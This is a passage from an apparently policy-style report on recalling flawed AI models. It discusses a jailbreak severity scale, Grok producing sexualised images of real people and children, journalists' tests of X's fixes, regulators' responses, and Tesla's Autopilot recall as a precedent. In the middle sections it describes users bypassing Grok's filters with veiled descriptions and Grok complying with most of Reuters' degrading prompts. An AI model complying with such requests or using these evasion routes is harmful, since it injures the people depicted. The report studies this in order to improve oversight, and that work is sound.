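The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if the flaw has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0.

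Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

Under this rule, Amazon's finding would probably be a CJS-0, because every model in Anthropic's own tests could produce the same demonstration. That score may be right, but it depends heavily on who does the comparison. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models could end the scoring at the first criterion. Amazon helped draft the scale, which offers some protection against this, as does a new reporting channel that lets outside researchers publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

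CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and then rate it. Its criteria overlap with Anthropic's but also include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long agent tasks. The response would depend on the rating. A minor jailbreak might need only a patch, a worse one might justify allowing access only to users who prove their identity, and cutting off the public would be the last resort.

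Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, but its scale doesn't set a level at which officials should suspend a model. In late November 2026 Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft, which suggests that the partners had not settled on a common version, though some may already use it privately. The government does not appear to have published a threshold for suspension either. The executive order calls for a classified threshold, but only to decide which new models qualify for voluntary review, not when a model already in use must come offline.

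## Checking whether a fix worked: Grok's images and Tesla's Autopilot

CAISI tested Fable 5's new safeguards, but the public knows its verdict only from Anthropic. More people checked two other fixes. In January 2026, X and xAI restricted the image tools of their chatbot Grok under pressure from several governments, and journalists then tested the restrictions. In December 2023, the carmaker Tesla changed its Autopilot software under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA ran its own tests of the change and opened an inquiry into whether it was good enough.

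### How Grok's flaw came to light

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk merged with his social network X in 2025. His rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026, and the AI firm is now called SpaceXAI. People could use Grok through its account on X, which posted its answers publicly, or through a separate app and website. The companies changed the two services separately, and British law treats them differently.

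In late 2025, X users found that Grok would undress real people in photographs. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) describes an image from 28 December of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. Grok generated an apology only because a user prompted it to, and xAI said nothing for days. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X first responded officially on 3 January, when it warned users that they could lose their accounts or face legal consequences for such prompts but announced no change to Grok.

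Outsiders had to estimate the scale themselves. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified about 2 per cent as appearing to be 18 or younger.

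Estimates of the number of images of children vary widely. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research organisation. The Canadian Center for Child Protection found 65 cases, according to The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*. Neither figure is a full count. The larger one is extrapolated from a sample, while the Canadian centre counted images that its reviewers identified in spot checks, which they relied on because X restricts access to its data. Some of those images showed known victims of past abuse.

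### Five changes and what testers found

X first limited the generation and editing of images in the second week of January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). DW adds that X also began to block users from generating such images, but only in places where the images were illegal.

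Grok's separate app and website did not change at the same time. Futurism cites 15 January reports from Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that both still produced photorealistic nude images of real people, including in the UK.

Nine Reuters reporters ran the most systematic public test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other with clothes on, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. In the first batch, on 14–16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade someone. In the second batch, on 27–28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

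The rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but a difference at least this large would still occur about 15 per cent of the time if Grok had not changed (this report's calculation, not Reuters'). Reuters couldn't tell whether the model, the company's policy or chance explained the difference, and X and xAI would not say what they had changed. Reuters also had no results from before the restrictions, so it couldn't measure how much they helped.

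The reporters saw that Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, which helped people whose pictures would otherwise have been shown to strangers. But the chatbot would still make the images when asked, so someone could make one to humiliate a colleague and share it elsewhere. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time, which suggests a much better filter was already possible.

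In June, Wired found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's own service. xAI removed the links Wired had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users had learned to replace direct requests with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Removing a link deletes one picture but does not stop users from making more the same way. Around the start of September, the news agency AFP ran its own test and again turned photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures.

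| Change in 2026 | Where it applied | What outsiders found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on generating and editing images, second week of January | X | X replaced it with stricter rules within days |
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing, 14 January | Grok's account on X, for all users | Far fewer public images, but the chatbot still complied with most of Reuters' prompts |
| Location block on generating such images, 14 January | Places where they are illegal | No published test by country |
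| Block on images of real people in revealing clothing, early 2026 | The separate Grok service | AFP could still make bikini pictures around September |
| Block on pornography and on sexually explicit chats with companion bots, by October | The separate Grok service, for UK users | No published test |

The last two rows of the table come from an October update by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which secured both changes in talks with the company. The block on revealing images is hard to reconcile with AFP's result. Perhaps AFP used another version of Grok, or its staff were in a country where the block didn't apply. Somebody would have to publish tests that record the service, country and date to settle the question.

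### Investigations without a verdict

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. A national block is quick to impose and gives a company a strong reason to act. Malaysia and the Philippines gave up that leverage when they lifted their blocks on the basis of X's announcement of its restrictions, even though Reuters was getting sexualised images from the chatbot in the same weeks.

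Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, but it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok service. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the UK's Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what search services return. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person therefore usually falls outside the Act unless the picture is pornographic. Although Ofcom had legal power over the X account, it had to rely on persuasion for the app.

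Ofcom's researchers also tested X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023), a page it has updated since. Ofcom has not published what they found. On a related problem, it has reported evidence that some accounts without an age check could still see pornography on X, and that X changed the service when Ofcom raised this. Ofcom says it continues to monitor those age checks.

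On 14 October Ofcom dropped the child-protection duties from the case, without making a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the case as still open. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must send the company a provisional notice and hear its reply. It could then fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For serious and continuing breaches, it could also ask a court to have the site blocked.

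The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had already ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The case also covers Grok's use in the systems that choose which posts people see, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). The case was still undecided on 3 December.

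Vergnolle, who studied X's compliance with the Act, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it was part of X's service or closely tied to it. If she is right, X had a duty to look for this flaw before the public found it.

Other authorities have looked at privacy and consumer protection. On 3 February, the UK's Information Commissioner began investigating how X and xAI use personal data. California's attorney general ordered the companies on 16 January to stop generating explicit images without consent, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. Canada's privacy commissioner published preliminary findings before SpaceX's stock market listing. InternetUA reports that the commissioner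 thought xAI may have broken privacy law by not building in safeguards from the start, and saw no evidence yet that the new limits worked.

Only the Canadian regulator appears to have said publicly whether it thinks the fix worked, and its opinion was provisional. The rest of the public evidence comes mainly from journalists. Private lawsuits may put more pressure on the company than regulators have so far. SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok.

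### Why the worst failure is the hardest to test

A tester checking whether Grok could still sexualise children would have to ask it to. In the UK it is a crime to possess such an image even if a computer made it. Since 6 February it has also been illegal to create, or ask for, an intimate image of an adult without their consent. A researcher without special permission could therefore commit an offence by checking the fix. Reuters avoided the problem by using its own reporters, who had agreed to take part, and by not asking for nudity.

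A regulator could extend that method by recruiting adult volunteers, writing several hundred prompts in plain and veiled language, and running them on the X account, the app and the website from different countries. It would repeat the prompts after each change and include harmless photo edits to see whether the filter had become too strict. For images of children, it could test whether the service refuses before producing anything, or examine the filter's scores on prompts alone. That would require the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

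X says it blocks people who post or engage with abuse material and reports them to the authorities. It also says its reports to a US child-protection centre led to 543 arrests this year. These measures may deter some people, but they do not show whether the image generator still complies with harmful requests.

### The EU ban of December 2026

The scandal led the EU to ban AI systems that make sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and companies may not sell or supply such a system in the EU, nor may anyone use one there. The Brussels Times reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. That is more than twice the limit for developers who break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. People can complain to the authorities or go directly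 to court.

On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep "nudification" apps from spreading. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* points out that these questions, sent under the Digital Services Act, do not imply that any of the four has broken the law. Stores and search engines are a sensible place to start because many such apps come from small developers who are hard to find.

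The ban clearly covers an app that exists only to undress people. It is less clear whether it covers a general image tool with a weak filter, or a generated picture of a person in a bikini, which is humiliating but may not count as explicit or intimate. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

Vergnolle doubts that new rules were the best answer when regulators had not yet enforced the existing ones. Her criticism is fair in X's case, since the Digital Services Act already required it to control such risks. But the Act's heaviest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, while the ban also covers small apps with no social network. Under either law, somebody still has to test whether a system makes the images after its developer says it has stopped.

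### Autopilot and the recall of two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from traffic, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas drove into scenes where emergency vehicles were at work. In June 2022 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covered about 830,000 cars.

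NHTSA's closing report, from April 2024, reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The agency found 59 crashes in which the driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive given how freely it let them use it, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do.

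Tesla met NHTSA several times from October 2023 and filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December. The filing covers 2,031,220 cars and describes the defect as controls that might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse of Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but would carry out a recall. NHTSA therefore never had to make a formal defect decision that Tesla could have challenged in court.

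The remedy was a software update sent over the internet, so owners did not have to take their cars to a garage. The update made the visual warnings more prominent, simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from motorways or near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose Autosteer for a time.

### The inquiry into the remedy

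On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation of the original defect and opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. It did so because updated cars had crashed and its first tests of them had raised concerns. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, that drivers could easily reverse it, and that Tesla had sent out further updates, outside the recall, that seemed to address the same problem.

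In a May letter to Tesla, the agency counted 20 crashes of updated cars in which Autopilot was thought to have been on. Its testers had also found no clear difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. The agency required Tesla to supply data on how drivers behaved before and after the update, and to explain how it had chosen the remedy and judged that it worked.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every accident. To judge whether it made accidents less frequent, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update. Even then, the counts could be too small to give a clear answer, as with Reuters' two batches.

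The test of the warnings is stronger evidence in one respect, because it examines the mechanism directly. If drivers get warnings no earlier than before, a fall in crashes would need another explanation. NHTSA had published no conclusion by October 2025, 18 months after it opened the query.

### The steps of a recall, applied to a model

| Step | For a car in the United States | What an AI model would need |
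|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The manufacturer has five working days to report a safety defect once it has identified one, and must also report certain crashes involving driver assistance | A duty to report serious incidents, and a shared form for describing them |
| Investigation | NHTSA screens complaints, then runs a preliminary evaluation and, if needed, an engineering analysis, with the power to demand data | Access to the model and its logs, and staff who can test it |
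| Defect decision | The manufacturer accepts that a recall is needed, or NHTSA decides after a hearing and can order one | A published threshold for harm, and somebody with the authority to apply it |
| Remedy | The manufacturer repairs, replaces or refunds, normally free of charge | A new filter, retraining, a rollback or withdrawal |
| Completion | The manufacturer tells owners, and reports every quarter how many cars it has repaired | A record of every host, version and customer still on the faulty model |
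| Follow-up | NHTSA can open a recall query, test repaired cars and press for another recall | The original tests again, with new ones the developer hasn't seen, before and after each update |

A recall's completion rate is a poor guide to safety when the repair prevents few accidents. If a recall reaches a share *c* of the cars and the repair prevents a share *e* of accidents in the repaired cars, the recall prevents *c* × *e* of all accidents, assuming every car carries the same risk. An internet update that reaches 99 per cent of cars and prevents 20 per cent of their accidents would prevent about 20 per cent of the total. A garage repair that reaches 70 per cent of cars and prevents 90 per cent of their accidents would prevent 63 per cent. For a hosted model, *c* can reach 100 per cent within hours, so nearly all the uncertainty is in *e*, which Reuters was trying to measure with Grok.

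### Where cars and models differ

Every car has an identification number and a registered owner, so NHTSA can look up a single vehicle and Tesla can write to its owner. AI models have no such register. This matters most for downloaded copies, which the developer cannot trace or change.

Crashes also leave better records than most AI harms. There is a damaged car, often a police report and sometimes data from the vehicle. Even so, NHTSA found large gaps, because Tesla mostly learned of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. A woman whose picture someone has altered in a private chat may never find out. Unusually, outsiders could collect evidence from the public posts on X, so moving the activity into private chats would make the problem look smaller than it is.

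NHTSA's system also depends on a product staying fairly stable, which is already less true of Tesla's cars because the company updates their software often. An investigator can at least put an old and an updated car on the same test track. Reuters could not compare versions of Grok this way, because it didn't know which version it had tested or whether the developer had changed it between the two batches. For a proper comparison, a developer would have to keep the faulty version available to testers after withdrawing it from the public, and record every change to the weights, the system prompt and the filters.

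The meaning of "defect" is the hardest part to transfer. The test in US law is whether a car poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Tesla's disagreement shows that this is open to argument, but NHTSA can compare a new case with decades of earlier recalls. Chatbots have no such record, and some of what critics call faults may be deliberate. Grok had a "spicy" mode, and Musk had said that it might allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film. Regulators need no new definition for sexual images of children, which are illegal in most countries, but they would need one for a humiliating picture of a clothed adult, for sycophancy or for a narrow jailbreak.

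The Autopilot case offers a useful precedent for assigning blame. Tesla told drivers to pay attention, but NHTSA did not accept that a warning was enough, because drivers would predictably misuse a system that made misuse easy. X similarly told users not to ask for illegal images. A regulator could apply NHTSA's reasoning to an image generator and require its developer to design for the requests people actually make.
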